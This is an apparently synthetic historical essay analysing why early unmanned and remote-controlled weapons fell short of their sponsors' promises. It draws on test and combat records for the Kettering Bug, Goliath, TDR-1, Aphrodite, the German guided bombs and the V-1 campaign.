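# Why early autonomous and remote-controlled weapons underdelivered

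## What these weapons were meant to do, and how failure is measured

Autonomous and remote-controlled weapons reach or engage a target with nobody on board. Some follow instructions set before launch, others obey a remote operator, and others detect a target with their own sensors. Inventors were already discussing them in the first decade of powered flight, and armies and navies have funded them since the First World War. Most of the early ones achieved far less than their sponsors had promised. Choosing between the competing explanations requires care about what "failure" and "cause" mean.

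### Four ways of guiding a weapon without a crew

The operator of a remote-controlled weapon makes the decisions and sends commands by wire or radio. The German army's Goliath, a small tracked vehicle of the Second World War, carried a demolition charge and trailed a cable back to its operator. The data link is the channel that carries commands to the weapon and pictures or readings back to the operator.

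Preset guidance needs no control link, because technicians fix the weapon's course and distance before launch. After that, the weapon can't correct them by sensing the target or receiving an operator's commands. Keane and Carr (2013), in *A Brief History of Early Unmanned Aircraft*, describe this method in the Kettering Bug, a small biplane that the US Army ordered in January 1918. The ground crew forecast the winds along the route and estimated how many turns the engine would make before the Bug reached its target. A gyroscope held the heading and a barometer controlled the height. After the estimated number of turns, a mechanism cut the engine and released the wings, and the rest fell as a bomb. If the wind forecast was wrong, the Bug missed, since nothing on board could detect the error.

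A homing weapon uses its own sensor to detect its target. According to CNAS (2021), a Washington research institute, the first one that American industry mass-produced was the Mk-24 "Fido", a torpedo that aircraft dropped against German submarines from May 1943. Underwater microphones around the torpedo's middle picked up the submarine's noise, and the torpedo steered towards the sound.

In an automatic mode, a system classifies and engages targets unless an operator stops it. Watts explains in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* to the British Parliament that Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against missiles, can detect, track and engage targets by itself once the crew switches this mode on. The Aegis air-defence system on American warships also has an automatic mode.

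Specialists use more categories. *Missile Control and Guidance Systems*, a chapter in the US Navy textbook Naval Ordnance and Gunnery, lists eight basic systems. Several of them, such as inertial and celestial navigation, let a weapon check its own position without sensing the target. Many weapons also switch methods on the way, flying to the right area on autopilot and homing only at the end.

| Date | Event |
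| --- | --- |
| 1918 | The US Navy's "flying bomb" covers 1,000 yards in March; the Army's Kettering Bug flies that autumn |
| 1924 | US Navy operators fly a seaplane by radio from take-off to landing, a world first |
| 1938 | US Navy gunners practise on radio-controlled target drones |
| 1943 | The Fido homing torpedo enters combat |
| 1944 | Germany launches the V-1, a pilotless flying bomb; the US Navy sends television-guided TDR-1 drones against Japanese positions |
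| 1950s | The US Air Force develops the Snark, a cruise missile of intercontinental range |
| 1964–75 | American reconnaissance drones fly 3,435 missions in the Vietnam War |
| 1970s | Small computers, terrain-matching guidance and compact jet engines make cruise missiles accurate |
| 1991 | The Gulf War revives American interest in unmanned aircraft |
| 2023 | The US Department of Defense announces Replicator, a programme to field cheap drones in the thousands |

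### Why sponsors wanted them, and what they promised

The attractions of these weapons have changed little in a century. According to Werrell's *The Evolution of the Cruise Missile* (1985), a machine built for one trip with no crew is cheap, can be sent in large numbers, and can go where commanders would hesitate to send people. Range was another attraction. A naval lieutenant who watched a 1916 trial noted that the device outranged any gun, though he doubted its military value because it would strike a city more or less at random. The wish to spare crews was well founded. Keane and Carr count 16 American reconnaissance flights near or over hostile territory that came under fire between 1950 and 1969, and 163 people died.

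The promises went well beyond this. In late 1917 Major General George Squier, the US Army's Chief Signal Officer, appointed a four-man board to look into flying bombs. Three members advised against the idea. The fourth, the inventor Charles Kettering, supported it and received the contract. On 4 October 1918 one of Kettering's Bugs flew in wide circles for 45 minutes and crashed some 20 to 25 miles from its starting point. In a letter dated the next day, Squier told the Chief of Staff that the weapon had "demonstrated its practicability" and compared it with the invention of gunpowder. The officer in charge expected 10,000 to 100,000 of them to be built at $400 to $500 each.

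The Navy made similar forecasts. On 29 October 1918 its team wrecked the last of its purpose-built flying bombs. According to Werrell, Rear Admiral Ralph Earle reported three days later that by the following spring such a machine could probably carry 1,000 pounds of explosive up to 75 miles, land within about a mile and a half of its target, and cost $2,500.

These letters were requests for money from sponsors in a weak position. Werrell writes that for most of its history the cruise missile was a sideshow that a few officers or a single company promoted. Rival weapons competed for the same funds, and Keane and Carr add that the senior officers who had to approve pilotless aircraft were often pilots. A sponsor in that position has reason to make the biggest promises while little is known about the weapon. This is an inference about motive, but the sequence of events in October 1918 fits it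 well.

### Three meanings of "underdelivered"

Some of these weapons did not work. The Kettering Bug succeeded in 8 of 36 test flights.

Other weapons worked but made little difference. The TDR-1 entered combat in the Solomon Islands in 1944, and about three in five of the drones that reached the target area counted as successes. By then the main fighting had moved far to the north, and Keane and Carr judged that the strikes had little effect in the South Pacific.

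A third group of weapons worked, but an alternative was less expensive or required the buyer to give up less. In a 1971 demonstration, an armed version of an American reconnaissance drone flew about 100 miles and hit the side of an old destroyer escort. The Navy cancelled it anyway. The competing Harpoon missile worked in all weather and could be fired from many kinds of platform.

People who argue about whether a weapon "failed" often mean different things by the word, and each kind of failure has a different remedy. Better gyroscopes might have saved the Bug, but not the TDR-1, which arrived in a theatre that no longer needed it.

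### Six candidate causes and a test

Werrell's own account of why cruise missiles disappointed before 1970 runs through unreliability, inaccuracy, components that developers had not patiently tested and fitted together, lukewarm services, and bombers and ballistic missiles that did the job better. All of that may be true, but it leaves open which of these mattered most. Four of the usual explanations concern how a weapon meets the world:

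- Sensing: finding out where the weapon is, where the target is, and what the target is.
- Integration: making the parts, the operators, the supply system and other forces' equipment work together.
- Doctrine: the role a force assigns to the weapon, with the organisation and training that go with it.
- Countermeasures: anything the enemy does to make the weapon fail, such as jamming, shooting, hiding or deceiving.

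Two rival explanations are more mundane and may account for much of the record. One is mechanical failure, such as a stopped engine or a stuck valve, which would have defeated the weapon even with perfect sensors and no enemy. The other is that a better alternative became available.

We can sort these causes by asking whether fixing one alone would have brought the weapon near the result its sponsors promised. Usually nobody can test this, but occasionally the people in charge did so unintentionally. Clark (2000), in *Uninhabited Combat Aerial Vehicles*, describes Compass Arrow, a high-altitude reconnaissance drone that the US Air Force ordered from the Ryan company in 1966. It suffered from leaking fuel tanks, engines that ran down early, faulty control actuators and navigation errors. Engineers fixed these faults one by one, and in 1971 the drone flew eight test missions at up to 81,000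 feet and earned an excellent report. By then the Vietnam War was winding down, and Washington's opening to China had ruled out flights over that country. The programme's cost had risen from an estimated $35 million to well over $200 million, and the Air Force melted the aircraft down, keeping only the engines. By this test, mechanical unreliability does not explain the failure, because fixing it did not save the programme. Of the six labels, doctrine comes closest, though the drone lost its role more through diplomacy than through any Air Force decision.

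The test is harder to apply when one repair creates another fault. On 17 October 1918 the US Navy's team launched a pilotless seaplane whose distance gear malfunctioned, and observers last saw it flying steadily out over the ocean. For the next launch, twelve days later, the officer in charge allowed only two gallons of fuel so that the machine could not get away. As the catapult fired, the fuel surged to the back of the nearly empty tank, the engine stalled, and the last Curtiss flying bomb was lost. The programme had already found that controls good enough for the seaplane could not manage the faster aircraft that its designer, Elmer Sperry, had requested. "Fixing this cause alone" is therefore an idealisation, and any answer involves a judgement about what else the repair would have upset.

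### The chain of stages

A weapon has to get through a sequence of stages, and failure at any one of them ends the attempt. For a flying bomb the stages might be launch, flight, finding the target, surviving the defences, and effect on the target. The chance that the whole attempt succeeds is

P(success) = P(launch) × P(flight | launch) × P(finding | flight) × P(survival | finding) × P(effect | survival)

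The vertical bar means "given that the stage before it succeeded". *Probabilistic Models for Military Kill Chains* (2025) derives this product by assuming that each stage either succeeds or fails, and that no stage can succeed unless the one before it did. If the last stage succeeds, all the others must have succeeded too, so the probability that the last stage succeeds is the product of all the probabilities in the row.

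Suppose a weapon has five stages, and its overall chance of success is the product of the chances that each stage works. If each stage works 90% of the time, the weapon succeeds 59% of the time. If each works 80% of the time, the weapon succeeds only 33% of the time.

The same arithmetic applies to the parts inside the machine. In a RAND Corporation paper, *Reliability in Guided Missile Systems*, Carhart (1952) calculated that a missile with 50 essential components, each 99 per cent reliable, works about 60 per cent of the time, and one with 300 such components works 5 per cent of the time. Aircraft are less vulnerable because they carry spares and a copilot, while in most missiles of the period any single failure was fatal. The US Department of Defense's *Electronic Reliability Design Handbook* (1998) traces the rule behind this arithmetic, probably the first reliability model, to the team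 that built the V-1.

The formula also shows whether a weapon's failure has one main cause. Raising one stage's probability of success from p to 1 divides the overall probability by p. If all five stages stand at 0.8, perfecting any one of them raises the overall probability only from 0.33 to 0.41, so no single repair would make the weapon reliable and the failure has no main cause. If four stages stand at 0.95 and one at 0.2, bringing the weak stage up to 0.95 raises the overall probability from 0.16 to 0.77, so that stage is the main cause of failure.

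Multiplying success rates measured separately for each stage can give a misleading overall rate. For parts, Høyland and Rausand (1994), in *A brief history of reliability*, caution that the simple product rule holds only under special assumptions, chiefly that failures are independent. Using each stage's chance of success given that the earlier stages succeeded avoids that assumption, but the data are hard to get. For example, a test on a range on a clear day doesn't measure the chance of finding the target after a real flight through weather and gunfire. A Strategic Air Command paper at the *6th Joint Military-Industry Guided Missile Reliability Symposium* (1960) also warned against multiplying measured success ratios, because the samples were small. Its example was a missile that succeeds in half of ten realistic firings, for which the usual 95 per cent interval runs from about 19 to 81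 per cent.

### Why a demonstration covers so little of the chain

In late 1917 US Navy pilots made over 100 flights in seaplanes fitted with Sperry's automatic controls. On each flight the pilot took off, watched the controls hold the course, waited for the mechanism to signal the dive, and flew home. Squier saw one of these flights on 21 November, in which the aircraft covered more than seven miles. On 26 November he urged an Army programme "with all possible vigor". The flight he saw had tested the controls in the air, but not a launch without a pilot. The Navy first tried such a launch between 21 and 26 November, and it ended in disaster. The next four attempts also failed.

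The 1942 trials tested more of the attack sequence. US Navy controllers, guiding drones by television, completed 47 of 50 runs satisfactorily. One of the targets was a raft towed at 8 knots. The Navy ordered 500 assault drones and 170 control aircraft. The runs were good evidence about the data link and the steering, but they could not show whether the drones would survive enemy fire or whether there would be a target worth hitting when they arrived.

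There are ordinary reasons for this. Test machines are expensive, so a pilot stays aboard to save them, and testers don't want live gunfire on a range. *The Experimental Determination of Guided Missile Reliability* (1954) argued that laboratory tests can't make up the difference, because a missile in flight meets too many stresses at once for bench tests to reproduce, and that only flights give a useful estimate of reliability. Carhart also warned that without good data on real conditions, designers would build missiles to survive the tests instead of those conditions.

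### What each kind of evidence can show

Combat records cover the whole sequence from launch to target, including the enemy's effect on it, but they rarely explain why a weapon disappeared over hostile ground. Flight tests give reliable counts of failures at launch and in flight, but surprisingly often the causes remain unknown there too. After 1945, American crews fired 68 captured V-2s, the German ballistic rocket, and 36 failed. Carhart reports that investigators established the cause in only 6 of those cases. Auditors of weapons programmes can trace costs, delays and changing demands, but usually have no combat results to check them against. Accident investigators reconstruct a single event in great detail. Their work provides the best evidence of how interactions between operators and machines go wrong, but one event cannot show how often the same system worked correctly. Comparing old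 forecasts with results measures the gap between promised and actual performance but does not explain it.

All of these can mislead if the weapons under study are only the ones that failed. Finding a weak data link in every failed drone proves little unless the successful drones are checked for weak links too. Ryan, the maker of Compass Arrow, also built the Lightning Bug, which did most of the American unmanned reconnaissance over Vietnam. The same type of transport aircraft launched both drones from under its wing, and helicopters caught both in mid-air on their return. Each Lightning Bug lasted only about three and a half missions on average, yet the Air Force kept paying for improved versions throughout the war. Someone who studied only Compass Arrow might reasonably blame its failure on the awkward mid-air recovery, which gave constant trouble, or on the general fragility of drones,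 although the Lightning Bug had the same recovery method and was also short-lived.

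## Combat records of remote-controlled weapons in the Second World War

From 1942, German and American forces used remote-controlled weapons in land battles and against ships and fortified sites. A person steered each weapon by wire or radio, so no machine had to recognise a target. But the operator still had to see the target, either directly or on a television screen, and this caused trouble for every weapon. Engine failures and enemy fire also caused problems, and in one case the navy that had ordered the weapon no longer needed it.

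### Goliath and the Borgward IV

The German army wanted the Goliath to carry explosives to bunkers, minefields and tanks so that engineers did not have to. The idea came from a French prototype that the Germans recovered from the Seine, where its owners had dumped it in 1940. According to the military history blog Weapons and Warfare, Borgward's design was about 1.5 metres long, with two electric motors, a 60 kg charge, and 6 mm of armour at the front but none at the sides.

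The Goliath unwound a three-strand cable behind it as it drove forward. Two strands carried the driving commands and the third set off the charge. *Back to the Drawing Board*, an article on the vehicle, gives the cable's length as 650 metres, the top speed as 6 miles per hour and the ground clearance as 11.4 centimetres, roughly the height of a kerb.

German factories built 7,564 Goliaths, of which 2,635 were electric and 4,929 were the later, petrol-engined version. Published figures of about 4,900 cover only the petrol version, while those of about 7,500 cover both. The history website HistoryNet reports a total of 7,579, which matches a slightly different count of 2,650 for the electric version. The army changed engines because the electric Goliath cost 3,000 Reichsmarks and was hard to repair in the field. The petrol version also carried more explosive (75 kg, later 100 kg) behind 10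 mm of frontal armour.

Goliaths first went into action near Sevastopol in June 1942, and by 1944 ordinary engineer battalions were receiving thirty each. An American intelligence bulletin quoted by HistoryNet reported that the operator had to see both the vehicle and the target, that the vehicle could not cross very rough ground, and that at 5 to 12 miles per hour it was "definitely vulnerable to small-arms fire". Weapons and Warfare also reports that bullets through the sides easily stopped a Goliath, though the petrol version was somewhat more resistant. In Normandy, shellfire cut the cables.

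The fullest record comes from the Warsaw Uprising of August to October 1944, when the Polish Home Army held barricaded streets against German armour. Polish sources identify at least 56 attacks with about 92 Goliaths, little more than 1 per cent of production. The defenders built low barriers of scrap and paving, nicknamed "Little Davids", that the Goliaths could not climb. A few people crawled through the ruins and cut the cables with axes or wire cutters. Preparing a Goliath took five or six men, and this drew fire before the vehicle had moved. Some still got through, and Polish sources blame Goliaths and Borgward IVs for wrecking or badly damaging St John's Cathedral, the Bank Polski building and the Mostowski Palace, among others.

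According to a history of the German battalion that operated Borgward IVs in Warsaw, sending assault guns and demolition vehicles forward piecemeal did not work. The battalion then switched to firing all the heavy weapons at one objective at a time and sending clearing parties ahead to open the street for the demolition vehicles. The vehicles had not changed, so if the new method did better, the earlier trouble was partly one of doctrine. But the clearing parties now faced much of the danger that the vehicles were supposed to spare soldiers.

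The Borgward IV, or B IV, lacked several of the Goliath's weaknesses, so it is a partial test of what was wrong with the Goliath. It worked by radio, so there was no cable to cut. Its armour, 8 mm on the early versions and up to 20 mm on the last, kept out rifle bullets. A soldier drove it to the edge of the fighting and climbed out. An operator in a tank or assault gun then steered it to the target, released its 450 kg charge, backed the vehicle away and detonated the charge by radio. At Kursk in July 1943, B IVs destroyed Soviet minefields and bunkers.

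Borgward built 1,181 B IVs before Allied bombing stopped production in October 1944, but HistoryNet rates both the B IV and the Goliath as only marginally effective outside Warsaw. The B IV was a bigger target than the Goliath, anti-tank rifles could pierce it, and its operator still had to keep both vehicle and target in view. Removing the cable and thickening the armour helped, but the B IV still fell short of what the army had hoped for.

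### The TDR-1 assault drone

The US Navy's TDR-1 was a twin-engined drone that could carry a torpedo or a 2,000-pound bomb. Its operator followed in an Avenger torpedo bomber, watching a television picture from the drone's nose instead of relying on a direct view. Early in 1942 the Navy was short of aircraft carriers and was looking for a way to suppress the Japanese defences at Rabaul in the South Pacific.

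The demonstrations that spring were impressive. On 9 April, according to Werrell, the camera on an old torpedo plane flown as a drone picked up a destroyer 8 miles ahead. A control plane 20 miles from the drone guided it to within 300 yards of the ship, where it released a torpedo that ran under the hull as planned. Ten days later, another drone's camera picked up a towed raft at 4 miles, and a control plane 30 miles away flew the drone into the raft.

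Keane and Carr date the destroyer test to March and put the control plane in the raft test only 11 miles behind the drone. They also report that across the 1942 trials, the greatest distance between drone and control plane that still gave a clear television picture was 6 miles. An operator who has to stay within 6 miles of the drone is far more exposed to the target's defences than one who can stay 30 miles back.

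The Navy's leaders disagreed about how many drones to build. Admiral Ernest King, the Chief of Naval Operations, wanted to introduce them in large numbers to avoid repeating the piecemeal use of tanks and poison gas in the First World War. A plan for 1,000 drones would have required 10,000 men, including 1,300 aviators, and $235 million. Rear Admiral John Towers, who ran the Bureau of Aeronautics, had pushed for the drone's development, but he opposed mass production until the drone proved superior to conventional weapons. Werrell calls this a "Catch 22", since a weapon that exists only in small numbers has little chance to prove itself at scale.

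King accepted a cut to 500. The Navy added 1,500 in 1943, then reduced the whole programme to 388 in March 1944. The manufacturer, Interstate, had fallen behind. The Navy had picked a firm from outside the aircraft industry to avoid disrupting production of ordinary aircraft.

Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, did not want the drones by then. His carriers were beating the Japanese navy and seemed to do everything better, and the drones were difficult to maintain in the field. King ended the programme on 8 September 1944, before the main combat trials began on 27 September, so their results can't have influenced him. He could have known about a demonstration on 30 July, when drones attacked a beached Japanese merchant ship, but that had gone well, with two direct hits and two near misses.

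The Navy went ahead with the trials anyway and expended 46 drones by 26 October. Werrell gives the outcomes, from which the shares follow:

| Outcome | Drones | Share of 46 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reached the target | 29 | 63.0% |
| Lost to mechanical faults | 9 | 19.6% |
| Lost to television faults | 5 | 10.9% |
| Lost to Japanese anti-aircraft fire | 3 | 6.5% |

Equipment faults accounted for 14 of the 17 losses on the way. But Keane and Carr count only 18 of the 29 arrivals as successes, which is 39 per cent of the 46. The largest single group of failures, 11 drones, came after reaching the target area. If the Navy had cured every mechanical fault and the rescued drones had done as well as the others, the success rate would have risen to about 49 per cent. If every arriving drone had succeeded, it would have been 63 per cent. A poor picture, a small target or a badly judged final approach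 could explain the 11 failures, but Werrell's categories don't cover them.

The loss of only three drones to gunfire is weak evidence that the drone could survive, because its targets were bypassed garrisons, gun positions and supply caves rather than a fleet protected by fighters. This didn't matter much to the programme's fate, because Nimitz already had his carriers.

### Aphrodite and Anvil

Aphrodite was the US Army Air Forces' attempt to destroy bomb-resistant sites, especially Germany's concrete V-weapon sites in northern France. Crews stripped worn-out B-17 bombers and packed each with up to 18,500 pounds of explosive. The aircraft could not take off by remote control, so a pilot and a technician flew it up, armed the explosive and parachuted out over England. An operator in an accompanying aircraft then steered it to the target.

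*Precision Guided Munitions* (Gillespie, 2002) describes the first guidance system, which used two radio receivers from Azon, an American bomb that could be steered only left or right. One receiver controlled turns and the other pitch, while a radio altimeter maintained altitude. A smoke generator marked the flight path so that the operator could follow it.

Werrell's account of the Army's missions covers 17 bombers:

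| Date | Bombers | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 August 1944 | 4 | One crashed with its pilot aboard; the Germans shot one down; one overshot by 500 feet; one fell 1,500 feet short |
| 6 August | 2 | One crashed in England, one in the North Sea |
| 11 September | 1 | German fire brought it down 300 feet to the right of the target |
| 14 September | 2 | Both failed, one of them missing by 200 feet |
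| 15 October | 2 | Anti-aircraft fire downed one; the other hit a town a quarter of a mile from the target |
| 30 October | 2 | One disappeared over Germany, one over the North Sea |
| 5 December | 2 | Anti-aircraft fire destroyed one; ice brought down the other |
| 1 January 1945 | 2 | One hit houses two miles beyond the target; one crashed five miles short |

None of the remote-controlled bombers hit its target. Gunfire stopped four, six missed by between 200 feet and five miles, and another six crashed, iced up or vanished on the way. Werrell gives no cause for the last of these. Keane and Carr describe the final missions differently. They treat 30 October as the last one and say that one of that day's bombers landed near the submarine pens on the German island of Heligoland, causing significant damage and casualties, while the other stopped responding to commands and flew on until it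 crashed in Sweden. At least one bomber came down intact in Germany. In December General Henry Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces, cabled to ask whether anyone had sent aircraft to destroy it.

The Navy's parallel project, Anvil, used B-24 bombers with television and a different radio system. The first bomber exploded in the air on 12 August, killing Lieutenants Wilford Willy and Joseph Kennedy Jr, John F. Kennedy's elder brother. The second had a poor television picture and missed its target, though it demolished some German facilities on Heligoland.

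Aphrodite failed at so many stages that one repair could hardly have rescued it, and the Army tried several. It added television, a compass reading that the operator could see from the control aircraft, a device for descending to a set height, a radio beacon, and later throttle controls. In late October headquarters also ordered that the remaining bombers be used against German cities, which were easier to hit than bunkers. Werrell found that neither the new equipment nor the new targets made any appreciable difference.

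General Carl Spaatz, who commanded the American strategic bombers in Europe, wrote to Arnold in December that letting the aircraft land all over Germany would achieve nothing significant. He halted the launches in late January 1945. They conflicted with the American doctrine of precision bombing, but according to Werrell the more important reason was that the scheme did not work. Bad weather disrupted it, and the aircraft were inaccurate and vulnerable to anti-aircraft fire.

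An Army review board added in February that the system was "extremely susceptible to enemy radio countermeasures" and needed ideal weather and visual contact between the two aircraft. The board was warning about what an enemy could do with radio, and Werrell attributes none of the actual losses to jamming.

### Fritz X and the Hs 293

Germany's radio-guided bombs began much better. According to navyhistory.au, an Australian naval history site, they were meant to sink the Russian navy and guard the Atlantic coast against invasion. The two types shared a radio-control system. The Hs 293 was a small winged bomb with a rocket motor, meant for ships without armour. Fritz X, which had no motor, weighed over 3,000 pounds, fell from about 18,000 feet and could pierce more than 5 inches of armour plate.

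The operator sat in the bomber with a joystick and watched a flare or lamp in the weapon's tail, keeping it lined up with the ship until impact. After releasing a Fritz X, the pilot slowed sharply so that the bomb moved ahead and the operator could see it and the ship along one line. The joystick changed tones on a radio signal. C.I.C. (1945), a US Navy magazine, explains that one pair of tones controlled left and right and another pair controlled height. The left and right tones alternated about ten times a second, and the dominant tone set the direction of the turn.

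According to *Fritz X* (Cox, 2018), the main weakness of this arrangement was that the bomber had to fly straight and level while the bomb fell, which made the aircraft an easy target for fighters.

In August 1943 an attack in the Bay of Biscay sank one Allied corvette (a small escort ship) and damaged another. On 9 September six bombers attacked the Italian fleet as it sailed to join the Allies. Two Fritz X bombs hit the battleship Roma, which broke in two and sank with 1,393 men (Gillespie counts only one hit). Off Salerno that month the same weapon severely damaged the British battleship Warspite and the American cruiser Savannah. According to an estimate in C.I.C., nearly half the bombs launched around that time hit or landed close enough to do damage.

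Over the whole campaign the hit rate was far lower. Isegoria's *The Nazi Smart Bombs* (2014), a blog post, reproduces counts by Martin Bollinger, who wrote a history of these weapons. About 1,200 left German airfields on 903 sorties. Crews launched about 700 (58 per cent), and about 470 of those (67 per cent) responded to guidance. Of the weapons that responded, at most 51 (11 per cent) hit a ship or damaged one with a near miss. The last step therefore had by far the lowest success rate, and only about 4 per cent of the weapons dispatched did any damage. Bollinger notes that operational testing had produced a hit rate of 50 per cent. At that rate, the 470 weapons that responded would have scored about 235 hits.

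German commanders may not have known how badly their guided bombs were performing. A poster in the forum thread *german guided bombs* quotes a Luftwaffe report on 319 bombs dropped by one bomber wing. According to the report, 215 of them worked and 49.3 per cent hit. If that percentage refers to the working bombs, about 106 hit, which is twice Bollinger's figure for the entire campaign. Crews leaving a defended anchorage at dusk could not easily tell a near miss from a hit, so Bollinger's lower figure is more credible.

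### Jamming

The first Allied jammers were ineffective because their designers believed the Germans were transmitting between 10 and 35 megahertz, when the real band was 48 to 50. C.I.C. remarks that the early jamming seemed to improve morale without affecting the bombs. Two American destroyer escorts, Frederick C. Davis and Herbert C. Jones, then crossed the Atlantic with receivers covering almost the whole radio spectrum and began escorting Mediterranean convoys in the hope of being attacked. On 6 November 1943 they logged signals between 48 and 50 megahertz just as observers saw guided bombs launched.

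During a two-hour attack on 26 November, shipboard operators heard about 20 control signals and jammed many of them with rebuilt equipment. People on deck reported that several bombs went out of control when the jamming started. The crew of the Jones delayed jamming long enough to record one signal clearly for the laboratories at home. According to Naval Gazing's *German Guided Bombs Part 4*, an Hs 293 sank the transport Rohna in the same attack, killing 1,045 American servicemen and 134 others.

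Jamming remained difficult even on the right band, because the Germans had twenty channels and the bomb's receiving aerial picked up signals from the bomber above better than signals from ships below. A bomb was usually in the air for less than a minute, and crews trained to find its channel and jam it within 15 seconds. They also had to avoid jamming the same bomb as the ship next to them.

British engineers looked for a way to jam the German receiver without first finding the channel that controlled the bomb. The receiver converted every incoming channel to a fixed internal frequency of 3 megahertz, so if a ship transmitted at 47 and 50 megahertz together, the receiver would produce an interfering signal at the difference between them. This method depended on having identified the internal frequency correctly. The Americans distrusted it, but the British turned out to be right. Meanwhile,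 the Americans devised a transmitter that would detect the control signal, tune itself to match, and steer the bomb into the sea.

By the spring of 1944 the Allies were assigning one to three jamming ships to every important Mediterranean convoy. The magazine C.I.C. reports that radio-controlled bombs hit no ships in those convoys, although German aircraft attacked many of them. In August the Germans launched about 20 guided bombs off southern France, where more than sixty ships carried jammers, and hit one landing ship. The magazine dates the bombs' last use to 19 August.

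Sources disagree about whether the Germans tried to counter the jamming. Cox describes a back-and-forth contest in which they quickly took steps to defeat the jammers. But Isegoria says they never really addressed the possibility of jamming, and C.I.C. found no evidence that they ever used frequencies outside the original band. If they didn't respond, one possible reason is that British fighters shot down the only German bomber equipped to listen for jamming, which Naval Gazing says happened in a raid on Corsica at the end of September 1943.

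### How much was jamming and how much was air cover?

Bollinger thinks Allied fighter cover was "by far the most important factor". He estimates that 112 of the 903 sorties ended with the loss of the bomber before it had launched a weapon, and that another 21 bombers were lost on the way home. At that rate, about one loss in every seven sorties, a pilot had only about a 20 per cent chance of surviving ten missions. The Luftwaffe never had more than six squadrons equipped for this work, so it could not absorb such losses for long.

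Direct losses explain only part of the shortfall. If the 112 lost bombers carried an average load, about 150 of the roughly 500 weapons that crews never launched went down with them. Fighters also forced the attacks into dusk and darkness, when operators had more trouble seeing the ship and the bomb. Smoke screens also obstructed their view. According to navyhistory.au, the fleet's guns began firing at the lone bombers high above, and the pilots had to dodge and lost sight of their missiles. Bollinger adds that a ship moving at over 20 knots and shooting back was almost impossible to hit.

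The order of events supports his ranking. In October and early November 1943 the Allies had no effective jamming, yet German crews attacking convoys were already finding it hard to sink ships. Working jammers were present at Anzio from the landings of late January 1944, but guided bombs still sank the destroyer Janus, the hospital ship St David and the cruiser Spartan within about a week. That same week, before Spartan sank, Allied fighters damaged one of the German units so badly that it withdrew. After the sinking, heavy bombers raided the airfield at Bergamo, which other German units were using. When the guided bombs returned a week later they achieved little, and in all of February the Allies lost one transport and one destroyer. The jamming ships had been off the beachhead throughout, but the attacking force had shrunk. The jammer operators were probably getting better with practice,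 which may explain some of the improvement.

The convoy record is the best evidence that jamming helped defeat the guided bombs. Torpedoes sank one of the jamming ships in April 1944, so attackers were still getting within reach of the convoys in the months when no guided bomb hit a ship in them. The report of no hits comes from the Navy's own magazine, and the German squadrons were weakening at the same time, but a complete absence of hits is hard to attribute to fighters alone.

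Jamming may also have caused some of the failures in Bollinger's figures, which show that about 230 of the launched weapons did not respond properly to guidance. A bomber crew would have had difficulty telling a jammed receiver from a broken one, so the Germans may have blamed unreliable equipment for some failures caused by jamming from a ship several miles away. Jamming can't explain the early malfunctions, because the jammers were then on the wrong band, and nobody can now say how many of the later ones it caused. Air cover probably did more than jamming to end the campaign, but the evidence does not support a percentage for either.

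### What such small records can establish

In the TDR-1 trials, mechanical faults destroyed nine drones and gunfire destroyed three. If the two dangers had been equal, a split at least that uneven would still occur about one time in seven, so the trials don't firmly establish which was the greater danger, even in that quiet part of the Pacific. Aphrodite's 17 failures in a row are compatible with a true hit rate of up to about 16 per cent. That calculation treats all 17 aircraft as the same weapon, although the Army kept changing the equipment.

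The evidence that drones did worse in combat than in tests is stronger. Operators completed 94 per cent of the 1942 test runs satisfactorily, but only 39 per cent of the drones succeeded in the 1944 combat trials (95 per cent confidence interval about 26 to 54 per cent). "Satisfactory" and "successful" may have been defined somewhat differently, but only a very large difference in definition could account for the whole gap.

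Comparisons over time can reveal more about causes than a tally of losses if few things change at once, but in wartime many usually do. A commander whose weapon is failing will change the tactics, targets and equipment together, as the Army did with Aphrodite, while the enemy makes changes of its own. King's cancellation of the TDR-1 is an unusually clear case because he made the decision before the combat trials began, so their results could not have caused it.

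## The V-1 campaign: a pilotless weapon against a changing defence

The American trials of 1944 used up a few dozen aircraft, but Germany launched more than ten thousand V-1 flying bombs at Britain between June 1944 and March 1945. British observers counted most of those that came near the coast. This record is large enough to show at which stages the weapon failed and how the pattern changed as the defence improved.

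### How the V-1 worked

The V-1 was a small pilotless aircraft with preset guidance. The shutters of its pulsejet engine, which Werrell compares to a venetian blind, opened to let in air and closed as the fuel fired, 50 times a second. The engine was cheap, but it did not run below about 150 mph, so a catapult on a 180-foot ramp launched the V-1 at about 200 mph. It crossed the English coast at roughly 340 mph and sped up to about 400 mph as it burned off fuel.

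A magnetic compass set the V-1's heading, a gyroscopic autopilot held it, and a barometric device controlled the height. A small propeller turned in the airstream and measured the distance flown. It armed the warhead after about 38 miles. After a preset number of turns, it fired two detonators, which locked the rudder and elevators and pushed out spoilers on the tail, putting the V-1 into a dive. The dive usually cut off the engine's fuel, so people on the ground learned to fear the moment the buzzing stopped.

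The V-1 carried nothing that could detect London, and Collier (1957), in *The Flying Bomb*, part of the British official history of the war, explains how the Germans came to accept this. In 1939 their Air Ministry wanted a missile that could hit military targets about 350 miles away. That would have required radio control, for which equipment was scarce, and the ministry shelved the idea. The conquest of France in 1940 then brought London within range of a missile with a short-lived engine, and in 1942 Hitler demanded terror attacks on British cities in reply to the bombing of Lübeck. A missile that only had to hit somewhere in a target as large as London did not need radio control.

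### The plan and the first night

In June 1943 Hitler told his military leaders that a new attack would reduce London to rubble and force Britain to surrender, according to *Flying Bombs and Rockets*, a chapter of New Zealand's official war history. German planners wanted to open fire from 64 sites on 15 December 1943 and to build up to 8,000 V-1s a month by September 1944.

Early trials gave mixed support for such plans. On 26 May 1943 the V-1 failed in a flying demonstration before some of Germany's top leaders, but they approved full production that day. In July one flew 152 miles and came down half a mile from its target. Werrell cites reports that a test in Italy against 20 fighters led the Germans to expect to lose only about one V-1 in ten.

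Factories began mass-producing the V-1 in late September 1943, while engineers were still changing the design. In December, Allied bombers attacked the first launching sites, which they recognised by their ski-shaped storage buildings. General Heinemann, who took command that month, replaced these sites with simpler ones that crews could assemble quickly from prefabricated parts. He also reported that the bomb might be ready in May or June. The best estimate Werrell found is that German industry built 30,000 V-1s, half the number planned.

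On 6 June 1944 the Allies landed in Normandy, and Colonel Max Wachtel, whose regiment fired the V-1s, received orders to begin firing six days later. The plan was to launch about 500 missiles on the first night. About 55 of the 64 sites had their launching gear, but two-thirds of them had never fired a trial shot, and essential safety equipment had not arrived. Collier reports that the crews launched ten missiles. Five crashed almost immediately, one disappeared, and four reached England, where one of them killed six people.

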